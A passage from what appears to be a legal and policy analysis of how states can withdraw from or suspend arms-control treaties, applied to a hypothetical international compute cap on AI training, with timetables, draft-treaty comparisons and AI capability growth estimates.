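This would avoid several of the problems A faces under Article 60. B's violation would not have to be material, or even to have happened yet. Preparations can be extraordinary events even when they break no rule, so unlike Hungary in the Danube case, A could validly give notice while B was still installing its chips. An honest mistake would also harm A less, because its withdrawal would probably stand even if the building turned out to be an aluminium smelter.

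B probably could not delay the withdrawal by objecting either. The procedure in Article 65 applies to a party that invokes a ground under the Vienna Convention, and Article 67 treats acts under a treaty's own provisions as a separate category. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of states that includes Japan, says that both Article X and the Vienna Convention's general rules apply to withdrawal from the NPT. The general rules do apply to matters the treaty leaves open, such as whether a state can revoke its notice. But it would be strange for them to add an open-ended dispute to the three-month notice period the parties agreed on.

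Despite these advantages, A would have to wait for the notice to expire. Until then, A remains fully bound by the cap, and a training run above it in the second month would be a breach. A could exceed the cap earlier only if it also had a lawful ground for suspension, and it would then again have to prove its case against B.

Article 44(1) of the Vienna Convention also normally requires a party using a withdrawal clause to leave the whole treaty. A could not drop the cap and keep its right to inspect B's sites, as it probably could with a partial suspension. When the notice period ended, A would lose both B's declarations and its inspectors' access.

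### Is the departing state's decision final?

Many lawyers think these clauses leave the decision entirely, or almost entirely, to the departing state. Evans quotes Nicholas Sims, who wrote that the state's own judgement is the "final authority on the matter", however faulty it looks to others. The words "decides" and "its" support this reading, as does the lack of any review procedure. Tom Coppen goes further and argues from the drafting records that a party may leave if it feels the treaty no longer serves its best interests, for instance because the nuclear powers have made too little progress on disarmament. That seems to go too far, because the drafters would not have needed the words "extraordinary" and "supreme" if ordinary disappointment were enough.

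Good faith limits a state's freedom to invoke these clauses. Cohn (1989), in *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, quotes the lawyer Egon Schwelb, who accepted that each state interprets the clause for itself but insisted that it do so in good faith. Schwelb could not believe that the parties had meant to abandon *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that treaties must be kept, for an unlimited right to escape. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2008 in a case between Djibouti and France. Their treaty let a state refuse legal assistance if it considered that helping would harm its essential interests. The Court accepted that this gave France very wide discretion, but held that France had to use it in good faith.

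A party fails a test of good faith if it uses its stated reason for leaving as a pretext, but not if it is simply mistaken. B might prove a pretext by showing, for example, that A's government had decided to leave before it noticed the power draw, or that it had refused an offer to inspect the building because it did not want its suspicion dispelled. Without such evidence, a tribunal would have little reason to replace A's judgement with its own. Guido den Dekker and Coppen, quoted by Evans, think the duty of good faith adds "no more than minor 'objectivity'" to the clause.

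Bunn and Timerbaev, who negotiated the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, see a stronger limit in the duty to give reasons for withdrawing. They think the drafters would not have required a state to explain itself to the Security Council and the other parties unless they could judge whether the explanation was adequate. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council may delay or stop a withdrawal that threatens international peace. In 2007, however, the American government told the other parties that the NPT gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal on the ground that the reasons for it are frivolous or improper.

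These positions can be reconciled because the Council's power comes from the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures on any state that threatens the peace, whether or not that state belongs to the NPT. The Council could therefore order a state to keep admitting inspectors even after a valid withdrawal. So the notice gives the Council time to use its existing power, and the Council does not need to decide whether the stated events were extraordinary.

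This safeguard would be weak in an AI agreement among the great powers. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto a Security Council decision, and each would surely veto one against itself. If A were one of them, good faith would be the only legal limit on its decision to withdraw, and enforcing that limit would require a tribunal with jurisdiction. The NPT does not provide one. Negotiators who wanted withdrawals reviewed would have to write review into the agreement, and they could limit it to whether the stated reasons were a pretext, to avoid deterring governments from joining.

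### North Korea's last day

North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. It cited joint military exercises by the United States and South Korea, and alleged bias by the IAEA, which was demanding access to undeclared sites. The withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea said it had "suspended" the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

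In a joint statement, the United States, Britain and Russia had questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. In Resolution 825 of May 1993, the Security Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, China would not agree to stronger action.

In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme, which North Korea later denied. That December North Korea ordered the IAEA's inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it lifted its suspension of the 1993 notice and declared that it would be outside the treaty the next day, since all but one day of the three-month notice period had already run. Bunn and Rhinelander point out in *NPT Withdrawal* that this left the Security Council one day to respond.

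North Korea counted the days correctly, but its legal argument was poor. The NPT does not allow a state to pause its notice period. If North Korea's statement of June 1993 revoked its notice under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, it needed to give a new notice in 2003, which would have kept it in the treaty until 10 April. The notice period is also meant to give other governments time to consider the withdrawing state's complaints. They could not have spent 1993 considering complaints that North Korea made in 2003, such as President Bush's description of it as part of an "axis of evil". And if a state could pause the notice period one day before it ended and resume it at any time, it could stay in a treaty for decades while being free to leave on a day's notice.

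Some lawyers think the defective notice made no difference to the outcome. Masahiko Asada and Frederic Kirgis both treat the three months as a promise, not a condition of leaving, so a state that broke the promise would owe reparation but would still have left the treaty. Evans finds this convincing because the treaty presents withdrawal as a sovereign right. But the three months seem better read as a condition, because a notice period that a state could ignore and then apologize for would not give the Security Council the time the drafters intended. Short notice would more naturally delay the withdrawal until the full period has passed.

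Governments avoided the question. The Council expressed concern in April 2003 and did little more until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. After a second test in 2009, it demanded in Resolution 1874 that North Korea retract its withdrawal announcement and return to the NPT at an early date. Evans reads the demand to return as implicitly accepting that North Korea had left. The parties to the NPT have never agreed on North Korea's status. Whether or not it is still a party, North Korea has not carried out its treaty obligations since January 2003, and a notice period ending in April would not have changed that.

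This is the only withdrawal from the NPT so far, and the state that withdrew was itself suspected of cheating. A clause that lets an honest party leave easily also lets a violator leave when it expects to be caught.

### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

The United States used the same kind of clause more carefully, without accusing its treaty partner of anything. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk had violated in the 1980s. The treaty prohibited the defences he wanted to build against missiles from smaller states.

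According to Evans, the United States made two main points in its note. The first was that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist in 1991 and the United States now had a cooperative relationship with Russia. The second was that other states and non-state groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and several states were developing long-range missiles. In the note, the United States said that these events jeopardized its supreme interests, but it did not call any of them extraordinary.

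Neither point fits the ordinary meaning of an extraordinary event very well, since one had happened ten years earlier and the other was a gradual trend. Still, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the withdrawal a mistake but did not claim it was unlawful. Rhinelander, a former legal adviser to the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, agreed with Bunn that the United States had acted lawfully. If reasons like these are sufficient, B's undeclared building would be more than sufficient reason for A to leave a compute cap agreement.

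The United States also waited until the treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and construction crews broke ground for new interceptor silos in Alaska two days later. The six-month wait made little difference to a programme that would take years.

### Iran's debate in late 2026

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970 and has often threatened to leave. The United States and Israel attacked its nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow in June 2025 and struck Natanz again during the war that began in 2026, according to the Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. On 28 March 2026 a lawmaker announced a fast-track bill to leave the treaty, although parliament had not met since the strikes began, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). The bill's supporters cited Article X and argued that membership had failed to protect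 Iran's nuclear sites.

In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The board voted 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against, and gave as its reason that Iran had failed to comply with its inspection obligations, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. Iranian lawmakers responded with another fast-track bill, which Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported on 20 September.

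By mid-November the argument had spread beyond parliament. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate in Iranian society and among those in power. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal. On 23 November NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора о нераспространении* (2026) reported that Ebrahim Azizi, head of parliament's national security committee, had said parliament was ready to pass an exit law urgently. The country's leadership would have to decide to withdraw first, and the law would give that decision a legal basis, as Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* makes clear.

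Iran's leadership does not appear to have decided to withdraw. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said that nobody had told the ministry of such a decision, and that Iran was still a party and considered itself bound, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

Abolfazl Zohrevand, another member of Azizi's committee, said in TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities* that the attacks had "pushed" Iran out of the treaty and that it did not need to announce anything further. Under Article X, however, Iran remains a party until three months after it gives notice, even if an attack gives it a reason to leave. A law passed in Tehran would not start that period unless the government then notified the other parties and the Council. If Iran had given notice on 24 November 2026, it would have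 been bound until 24 February 2027.

Iran's grounds would be hard to dismiss, because attacks on a country's nuclear sites are extraordinary, closely related to the treaty's subject matter and an obvious threat to national security. In 2021, before any of these attacks, Evans thought Iran already had arguably better grounds than North Korea or the United States did when they withdrew.

The main dispute would be over whether Iran was withdrawing in good faith. Other governments could argue that it was leaving to avoid inspections it was already obliged to allow, since its inspection agreement with the IAEA lasts only while it belongs to the NPT. Iran says that it has no intention of building a weapon and that the attacks have made normal inspections impossible. Both accounts may be partly true, and a test of good faith can settle little when a state has both a real grievance and something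 to hide.

So far Iran has used the clause mainly as a threat. In 2025 it warned that it might leave if Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions, but the three countries restored them anyway. Giving notice would make the threat more serious and still leave Iran three months to bargain. But it would also tell the states that have already attacked Iran that in three months it would be free of its promise not to build nuclear weapons. A party to an AI agreement might face the same problem if its rivals saw an unrestricted training run as a threat to their survival.

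### Clauses that bar exit during war

Some treaties delay a withdrawal if the departing state is in an armed conflict. Under Article 17 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is party to an armed conflict when its twelve-month notice period ends stays bound until it is no longer party to one. Under Article 20 of the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, a withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the state is engaged in an armed conflict at that point, the withdrawal cannot take effect until the conflict ends.

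In the summer of 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban convention. They were at peace, so their withdrawals took effect after six months. Ukraine could not leave because it was at war with Russia. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but in July Ukraine chose to suspend the convention instead.

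It is hard to find a legal ground for the suspension. Russia has never joined the mine ban, so Ukraine cannot invoke Russia's extensive use of mines in Ukraine as a breach under Article 60. Ukraine could more plausibly claim a change of circumstances, since it ratified the convention in 2005 and could hardly have expected an invasion on the scale of 2022. But Article 62 excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and the mine ban includes a special rule for states at war. Since the parties provided for war in general, they can hardly have meant a large war to release a state.

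Ukraine's best argument is self-defence. In its 2011 articles on how armed conflicts affect treaties, the International Law Commission accepted that a state defending itself may suspend a treaty that is incompatible with its self-defence. But the Commission did not intend this to override treaties designed to apply during war. The mine ban is one of those treaties, because its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines.

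The International Campaign to Ban Landmines objected that the convention does not permit suspension. The convention does not permit reservations either, so Ukraine could not have excluded wartime use when it joined. The objection seems right in law, but Ukraine was fighting an invader that used the banned mines freely, and its neighbours were lawfully leaving the treaty to prepare for a war that Ukraine was already in. Few governments in its position would keep to the ban because of Article 20.

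An AI agreement that barred withdrawal from taking effect during a war would face the same pressure. If it copied the wording of the nuclear prohibition treaty, a conflict unconnected with AI could keep a party bound long after its notice period had ended. A party that was losing a war might then suspend the agreement unlawfully and stop observing the cap, without giving the other parties the months of warning that a withdrawal would have given.

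### What a departing state still owes

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for its earlier violations. If B trained a model above the cap in March and its withdrawal took effect in June, the other parties could still demand reparation for the March run.

In September 2009, the Security Council applied this principle to the NPT in Resolution 1887. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing, and promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, some states active in NPT reviews saw the resolution as a negative development. The promise of quick action also depends on agreement among the Council's permanent members.

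It is less clear whether inspectors may keep investigating past violations after a state has left. In a 1994 article, Antonio Perez argued that the IAEA's right to inspect could survive a withdrawal. That would be desirable, because it is hard to hold a violator responsible if it can close its sites before anyone has established what it did. But Article 70 preserves only what existed before the withdrawal, and a general duty to admit inspectors looks more like future performance. The other parties would have a stronger case for an inspection that B had wrongly refused before it left, because their right to it had already arisen.

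### Making exit more expensive

North Korea's departure led to a series of proposals to make leaving the NPT harder. At a preparatory meeting in 2004, Germany suggested that a state should lose its right to withdraw if it was in breach of the treaty or if others *alleged* that it was. Bunn and Rhinelander report another proposal, that a state should first have to prove its full compliance to inspectors. Either rule would have stopped a violator from using Article X to leave. But the German version would also have let any party block another's departure by making an accusation. Under the same rule in an AI agreement, if A gave notice because it suspected B, B could accuse A of hiding chips that same day, and A would have to stay in the treaty.

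France instead proposed leaving the right to withdraw alone and reducing what a state could gain from it. A departing state could no longer use nuclear materials, facilities, equipment or technology that it had acquired as a party. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) published similar American suggestions, which cited the IAEA's existing rules allowing the removal of supplied materials and equipment from a state that does not meet its obligations. Under these suggestions, other parties could also direct their intelligence and interdiction resources at the departing state. Resolution 1887 later encouraged exporters to reserve the right to reclaim what they had supplied if the buyer ended its inspection agreement.

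None of this amended the NPT. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left, published another set of proposals in 2020. According to Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, Goldschmidt accepted that states could not be denied the right to withdraw, which the treaty expressly grants, and concentrated on dissuading them from using it. Ford blames the lack of progress on a failure to act rather than a shortage of ideas.

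Harsher consequences for withdrawal are a problem if they fall on every departing state alike. New Paradigms Forum's *What Like-Minded States Can do to Deter Withdrawal from the NPT* treats withdrawal by a state caught cheating as the most obvious threat to peace, but accepts that in rare cases a harsh response to a withdrawal would be inappropriate. Under a compute cap, the honest party might be the one that leaves. If A withdrew over B's secret training run and had to return its imported chips as a result, the rule would punish A and help B. Negotiators could require the return of chips only if the departing state was found to have broken the treaty, but someone would have to make that finding before the notice period ended.

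## How quickly a party could stop honouring an AI agreement

Governments do not appear to have agreed a compute cap yet, but researchers have drafted treaties that contain one. These drafts would make a state wait between four and twelve months to leave. Their terms on disputes and exit do not let a complying party suspend the cap because another party has broken it, so the complying party would have to rely on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention or leave.

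### Exit terms in the published drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a full draft treaty that bans AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. A party may withdraw under an extraordinary-events clause like that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It must send the UN Secretary-General a statement of the events, and its withdrawal takes effect six months after the statement is received. Miotti does not explain this period, which is about twice as long as the one in the two arms-control treaties that served as models. The draft requires parties to try to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means but sets no deadline, and it does not address suspension for breach.

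*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would make leaving much harder. (Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.) The draft agreement has the same limit of 10²⁴ operations, and an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern it. A party may withdraw for extraordinary events on twelve months' notice. During that year it must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves, which means handing over or permanently disabling its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment.

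Even then, the remaining parties may take "Protective Actions" against the departing state, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, if credible evidence indicates that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want these barriers to leaving because one country's exit might start a race that others would join. They chose twelve months to allow time for the dismantling, which they hope will make an attack unnecessary. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

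The draft moves much faster when one party accuses another of a violation. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If the Executive Council then finds a violation, it may require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The draft does not list suspending the limit for the complying parties among these measures. A violator could argue that the listed measures replace the ordinary right to suspend, since Article 60(4) preserves a treaty's own rules on breach. The complying party could answer that Article 60(4) does not make those rules exclusive. That seems the better reading, but the draft should state whether the right to suspend remains.

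Finke derived a notice period of four months from how long it takes to build a data centre. The scenario is that a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The parties need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Finke estimated that the fastest completed frontier data centre took around four months to build and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. Four months is fairly short for a treaty notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a 2010 survey.

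Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, partly because exits from earlier treaties caused so much controversy. That reasoning covers only threats from outside the agreement. If every capable state has joined, the main remaining danger is a party that cheats, and the complying parties could not leave until the agreement came up for renewal after five years. The four-month figure has a related weakness, because it depends on the notice period and the rival's construction beginning together, but B's building is already standing and drawing power when A first notices it.

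The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty rather than a proposal, and it is the easiest of the four to leave. Under Article 35, a party may denounce it at any time without giving reasons. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the Secretary General received it, which works out to a wait of between 90 and 123 days. The final clauses do not mention suspension, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose.

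Letting parties leave the convention easily does little harm, because it does not restrict the scale of training. It excludes national defence, does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. A state would gain no strategic advantage by leaving quickly. The convention's three-month withdrawal period is therefore a poor model for a treaty whose parties give up something they might urgently want back.

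### The running example as a timetable

Day 0 is the day A's intelligence service first reports the power draw and the missing chips. Suppose A's government needs ten days to check the report and take any formal step. Croatia took eight days in 2015 and India took two in 2025, so ten is realistic for a government in a hurry, though a careful one might need longer. If A takes more than ten days, every date in the table moves later by the number of extra days.

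The table shows the first day on which A might lawfully exceed the cap, except in the top row, which shows the day A simply exceeds it. All the dates are calculated on the assumption that every party receives A's notice on day 10, counting three, four, six and twelve months as 91, 122, 183 and 365 days. The withdrawal rows also assume that the treaty has an extraordinary-events clause.

| Route | Day | What A must show | Main legal risk |
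|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once and justify it later | 10 | A material breach by B, and an excuse for skipping the notice | A's run is itself a breach until a suspension takes effect |
| Article 65, special urgency, 14 days' notice, no objection | 24 | A breach that meets Article 60(2)(c), and harm that three months' delay would make irreparable | A tribunal finds that the case was not urgent |
| Suspension clause in the treaty | 25 | That B refused an inspection | B had a valid excuse |
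| Article 65, ordinary notice, no objection | 101 | A breach that meets Article 60(2)(c) | The suspicion was false, so A had no ground |
| Article 65, with an objection | No fixed date | The same breach, and a genuine attempt to settle | A tribunal holds that A had to keep performing |
| Withdrawal, 3 months | 101 | Extraordinary events, in good faith | B proves that the reasons were a pretext |
| Withdrawal, 4 months | 132 | The same | The same |
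| Withdrawal, 6 months | 193 | The same | The same |
| Withdrawal, 12 months | 375 | The same | The same; some drafts also take away A's chips |

B loses nothing by objecting, so A should plan for the row with an objection. On the reading most favourable to A, A could suspend the agreement once talks were deadlocked, though probably not before its three months' notice ran out on day 101. If both states had accepted conciliation and it took the full 850 days, the conciliation report would arrive on day 860.

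A withdrawal clause lets A leave the treaty on a date that B probably cannot delay. A could therefore send an Article 65 notice and a withdrawal notice on the same day. If nobody objects to the suspension, A can suspend the treaty and revoke its withdrawal notice. If B objects, A still leaves the treaty on day 101 under a three-month clause. The withdrawal period is thus the practical limit on how long B can hold A to the cap by objecting. A treaty without such a clause, like the one in the running example, has no reliable limit. Even if the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, Article 56 would require at least twelve months' notice.

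Stopping on day 10 saves A two weeks compared with a successful urgent notice and about three months compared with an ordinary one, but A takes on nearly all the legal risk in the table. A government might still accept that risk if it believed its survival depended on those weeks, but the risk would be hard to justify for a commercial lead.

The suspension clause in the table, which is invented, lets A demand a visit to any suspected site. B has 24 hours to grant access, and a standing panel then has seven days to decide whether B refused. If the panel finds that it did, B has seven more days to allow the visit. If B still refuses, A may exceed the cap fifteen days after its request.

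### What happens in AI during the wait

Whether day 25 or day 101 is soon enough depends partly on how long B's training run takes. Developers have an economic reason to avoid very long training runs, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods and overtake one already under way. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses this reasoning to put an upper bound of about 4.5 months on training time in today's unregulated conditions.

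The calculation assumes that each year chips give 1.37 times as much computing power per dollar, training methods become three times as efficient, and spending on frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5. The natural logarithms of these rates add up to about 2.67, and one year divided by 2.67 is 0.375 years, or 4.5 months (arithmetic). Epoch AI gives a longer economic limit on training time, about nine months. It found that frontier training times had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and expected them to reach the limit around 2027. Both limits are modelled ceilings, not measurements of runs in 2026, and the difference between them shows how much they depend on the assumed growth rates.

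Suppose B's run starts on day 0 and takes 4.5 months, ending around day 137. An unopposed Article 65 notice would free A from the agreement 36 days before B finished. A four-month withdrawal would free it five days before, and a six-month withdrawal 56 days after. But A may not notice the power draw until the run is half done. B would then finish about 68 days later, and only the routes in the top three rows of the table would free A in time to respond.

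A training run can be much shorter if it only has to break a low cap. Nvidia's H100 AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If training achieves 40% of that, 10,000 chips would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, and ten times the limit in 29 days (arithmetic). B could then complete the most serious breach in the running example before almost any lawful notice period ended. This is one reason to restrict clusters of chips as well as training runs. Scher and colleagues would ban clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At the same efficiency, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations (arithmetic).

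Construction time could also slow A down. If A has no suitable data centre and starts building one on day 10, the four- and twelve-month build times that Finke cites would make it ready between days 132 and 375. The invented treaty allows A to put up buildings and install declared chips during the notice period, so an unopposed Article 65 notice would add no delay, because A could not have started training by day 101 anyway. But if A already has enough chips running existing models for customers, it could switch them to training almost immediately, and each day of notice would delay that training.

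AI capabilities may also change while A waits. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Globaia gives a later figure of 129 days. The table shows the calculated effect of each rate if it continued.

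| Wait | Growth in task length, doubling every 89 days | Growth in task length, doubling every 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 2.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 6 months | 4.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 12 months | 17 times | 7.1 times |

These figures probably overstate what A would lose. They describe an industry in which many companies compete freely, and a working cap would presumably slow progress. B might not keep up with the old trend, because it would be training in secret with limited chips and staff. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models were already at roughly that level in the spring of 2026. Even so, three months could cover most of a generation of AI models, whereas it made little difference to most of the treaties the drafters of the Vienna Convention had in mind.

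### How a legal delay weakens the agreement itself

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes development when the pause begins, it needs twelve months to reach the point where the leader stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that waits a year before cheating needs only 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. To stay ahead, the leader must detect the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

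Gan's main example sets the time needed to restart, which would include any legal waiting period, to zero. The leader in that example needs at least 6.89 months in which it could still respond. With less time, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. The pause can therefore last until month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. A three-month notice period would move that limit up to about month seven. Any wait longer than about 5.1 months would make the agreement unworkable from its first day (arithmetic, using Gan's figures).

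This is a useful argument against long notice periods, but not a forecast. Gan chose the national payoffs for illustration and assumed that computing power doubles every six months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new global AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, and at that slower rate the catch-up time would fall more slowly. Gan also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in the same simulation, the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after a scheduled restart, so a temporary lead matters only if the follower can do something important with it.

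The position is worse for two countries with similar resources. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. A three-month notice period would leave the leader only about six weeks to discover the cheating.

### What Articles 57 and 60(4) allow

Negotiators can set their own waiting periods in place of those in the Vienna Convention. Article 57 allows parties to suspend a treaty as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all of them consent. Article 60(4) preserves any treaty provision that applies in the event of a breach. The five states could therefore decide in advance which violations permit suspension, who establishes the facts and how long everyone must wait.

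The whole-treaty rule in Article 44(1) applies to suspension clauses as well as withdrawal clauses, so if the five states want A to be able to suspend the cap while keeping the inspections, they must write that into the clause.

They should also include a sentence stating that the clause's own timetable replaces the one in Article 65. A right created by the treaty should fall outside Article 65, as withdrawal under a treaty's own clause probably does. But Article 57 is part of the Convention, so without that sentence B could argue that A is invoking a ground under the Convention and must wait three months. Another sentence should specify whether Article 60 remains available alongside the clause, since A may discover a breach that the drafters did not foresee.

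Finally, the clause should specify B's duties during a suspension, because an ordinary suspension would release B too and so reward its refusal. Article 72 lets a treaty provide otherwise, so the states could agree that any party blocking an inspection stays bound by the cap while the others are released.

### Suspension after a refused inspection

A clause that releases a party from the cap only if the other refuses an inspection handles most false alarms well. Suppose A suspects a building where B is in fact smelting aluminium. A demands an inspection, B admits the inspectors, and A stays within the cap. B has had to accept an unwelcome visit, but neither party has had to accuse the other of a material breach.

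A false alarm is more dangerous if B has an honest reason to refuse an inspection. The building might house a military command post, and B might rather see the cap suspended than let foreign inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem with managed access, which lets the inspected state cover sensitive equipment or limit which rooms inspectors enter, but requires it to try to satisfy the inspectors' concerns in other ways. For a data centre, B could let inspectors measure the power supply and cooling from outside the secure area. If the measurements showed that the site could not run thousands of AI chips, A should have no right to suspend.

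The clause could also tempt A to look for a pretext. If A wanted to exceed the cap, it could demand entry to B's most secret site, expecting a refusal. To guard against this, the treaty could require A to give specific reasons for suspecting the site and to accept managed access, and it could limit the number of requests. Scher and colleagues allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Such a limit prevents harassment, but A needs only one well-chosen request to create a pretext, so the duty to give reasons matters more.

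The right to demand an inspection must also work against a powerful state. Scher and colleagues require the suspected state to grant access within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus. While the United States and China are the council's only members, each could block an inspection of its own sites by withholding approval. A clause triggered by refusing an inspection would then never apply, because there would be no approved inspection to refuse. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within twelve hours. An AI treaty that relied on refused inspections would need a similar rule.

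### A body that rules within days

Someone has to decide whether B really refused or A's inspectors arrived with the wrong papers. If A decides for itself, the clause is quick but easy to abuse. A standing panel could decide within a week if the states appoint its members before any dispute arises and give it a narrow question, such as whether inspectors entered a building by noon on Tuesday, which it can settle from witnesses and camera footage. Experts could need months to determine whether B trained a model at ten times the cap.

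A panel that had to rule on the secret run itself within a week would make many mistakes, even if it were good at its job. Suppose, using invented rates, that one alarm in ten is real and that the panel upholds 90% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. Of 100 alarms, it would uphold nine real ones and nine false ones, so half of its findings against a state would be wrong. If each finding released the accuser from the cap, mistaken findings might start as many races as correct ones.

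The panel should therefore begin with a temporary seal on the suspicious chips, and release A from the cap only if B breaks the seal or refuses a visit. An innocent state usually has no need to do either, so the panel would no longer have to guess what an innocent power draw looks like.

Having to convince outsiders also makes it harder for A to suspend on a pretext, but it lets B obstruct the process by refusing to appoint a panel member or by questioning the panel's authority, as India has done with the Indus arbitrators. The treaty could name substitute members and let the panel decide without an absent party. It would also need a rule for a missed deadline. A rule that let A suspend would give A a reason to delay the panel, while a rule that barred suspension would give B a reason to do so. Letting a chosen official decide alone after the deadline would remove most of the benefit of delay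 for both parties.

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires an accused state to answer within days, but its dispute article sets no deadline for the Executive Council's ruling, so a fast procedure can stall near the end. They hope the procedure will be quick enough for states to wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from acting sooner if it thinks it must. A deadline for the ruling would make waiting easier to justify.

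### Release from the cap while monitoring continues

A clause that frees A from the cap but keeps the declarations and inspections running gives A less reason to suspend on a pretext, since A could not use the suspension to hide a larger programme. If the suspicion turns out to be false, the parties also have the records they need to bring A back under the cap.

But they cannot undo what A learned from a completed training run, so the treaty should specify what happens to the model. Under Miotti's draft, a state may not develop, possess or use an AI system above the limit. A would apparently have to give up any such model it had trained during the suspension once the suspension ended. That would discourage A from suspending the cap for commercial gain, but it might also discourage A from ending the suspension. A milder rule would let A keep the model under seal but forbid it to publish the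 weights or use the model to train other models.

A partial release could still start a race, which is its greatest weakness. If A is free to train a model of any size from day 25, C and D might fear A as much as they fear B and ask for the same freedom. The clause could limit A to the level B appears to have reached, or to a fixed multiple of the cap. It could also end A's release automatically if inspectors enter B's site and find nothing. Neither measure would work perfectly, because estimates of B's progress will be rough and A will tend to choose the highest, but they would give the other parties a reason to wait.

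Technical controls may matter more than any of these legal limits. Some proposals would build an agreement's rules into AI chips, so that the chips block forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements based on verification alone become unstable if states believe that even a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage. Built-in limits could then be safer, because a violator would have to defeat them first. But if B had secretly found a way to do so, A might need longer than B to remove the limits from its own chips. A right to exceed the cap on day 25 would be little use if A's engineers could not remove the limits until day 200, so the treaty would need a quick and safe way to unlock them after a lawful suspension.

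### The case for a slow exit

All these clauses are based on the assumption that A is safer when it is free to exceed the cap. Whether that is true depends on why the states wanted a cap. If they mainly feared that a rival would gain a military or economic advantage, A's own training run restores some of the balance. If they feared that nobody could control a sufficiently powerful model, a second run, whether secret or open, adds to the danger. A would then need a way to stop B, and a right to train would be of no use to it.

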